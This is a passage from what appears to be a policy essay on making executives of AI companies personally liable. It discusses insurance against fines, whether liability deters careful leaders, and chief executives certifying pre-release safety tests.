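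No standard of fault will stop a company from hiding problems from outsiders. The 1991 amnesty is encouraging because companies reported far more once reporting became cheaper. A law could reduce the penalty for an executive who reports a failure promptly and increase it for one who conceals it. Shapira and Zingales would also give employees who expose pollution a share of the penalty.

### Insurance and the supply of careful leaders

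A personal penalty does not deter executives if someone else pays it. Delaware does not let a company reimburse directors for a settlement in a suit brought on its behalf, but it does let the company buy them insurance, which covered the settlement for Boeing's directors. In principle, insurers could make companies safer by charging reckless ones more. But Tom Baker and Sean Griffith found in *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010), their study of this type of insurance, that insurers did little to monitor the companies they covered.

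Lawmakers can stop companies and insurers from covering executives' fines. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority forbids firms to pay the fines it imposes on their managers, and forbids insurance against them. Executives must serve prison sentences and bans themselves, whatever insurance they have. Deferring executives' pay for several years would also help, because the company could cancel it if a failure came to light.

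Personal liability might also deter careful people from becoming executives. Someone who takes the dangers of AI seriously will see a real chance of prosecution and may decline the job, leaving it to someone who thinks the dangers are imaginary. In *Park*, the Supreme Court said the requirements are "beyond question demanding, and perhaps onerous", but the public may expect them of people who choose to run businesses that affect its health. That is a good answer to the complaint that liability is unfair, but it does not show that careful people will still apply.

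Personal liability can deter careless people from executive jobs more than careful ones, depending on the legal standard. Suppose a careful leader has a 1% chance of failing to take reasonable steps, a careless one has a 10% chance, and the penalty would cost either of them $50 million. The careful leader expects to lose $500,000 and the careless one $5 million, so the rule deters the careless one more. If both instead faced the same 5% chance of punishment for accidents they could not have prevented, the rule would not favour the careful one. Even under the reasonable-steps standard, an overconfident leader may assume she has no chance of failing and take the job anyway. Regulators could identify some such people by interviewing candidates before they start, as British regulators can with senior bankers.

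### Harms too large to punish afterwards

The deterrence formula fails for the worst disasters. A company cannot pay more than it is worth, an executive can lose only her own fortune and liberty, and nobody would pay anything after a catastrophe that destroyed the courts. If a release carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion, the expected harm is $10 billion. For a company worth $1 trillion to face an expected penalty of that size, a court would have to take ten times what the company has.

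The law often punishes dangerous conduct before it causes harm, as it does with drunk drivers who get home safely. John Park, the president of Acme Markets, was convicted over the state of a company warehouse, and the government did not have to show that Acme's food had made anyone ill.

Since 2002, American chief executives have had to certify their companies' financial reports, and one who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison. An AI law could similarly require the chief executive to sign a statement before each major release that the company has finished the tests it promised and told its evaluators the results. A false statement would be an offence from the day the executive signed it, even if the model never hurt anyone. Prosecutors could prove the offence from test logs, without having to trace a disaster back through everyone who contributed to it.

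Having to sign would not stop a leader who sincerely believes that a dangerous model is safe and has finished every test anyone thought to require. The threat of punishment would not deter her, because she does not expect to do anything wrong. Only someone with the power to refuse the release could stop her, and the MONITOR Act would give the government that power.
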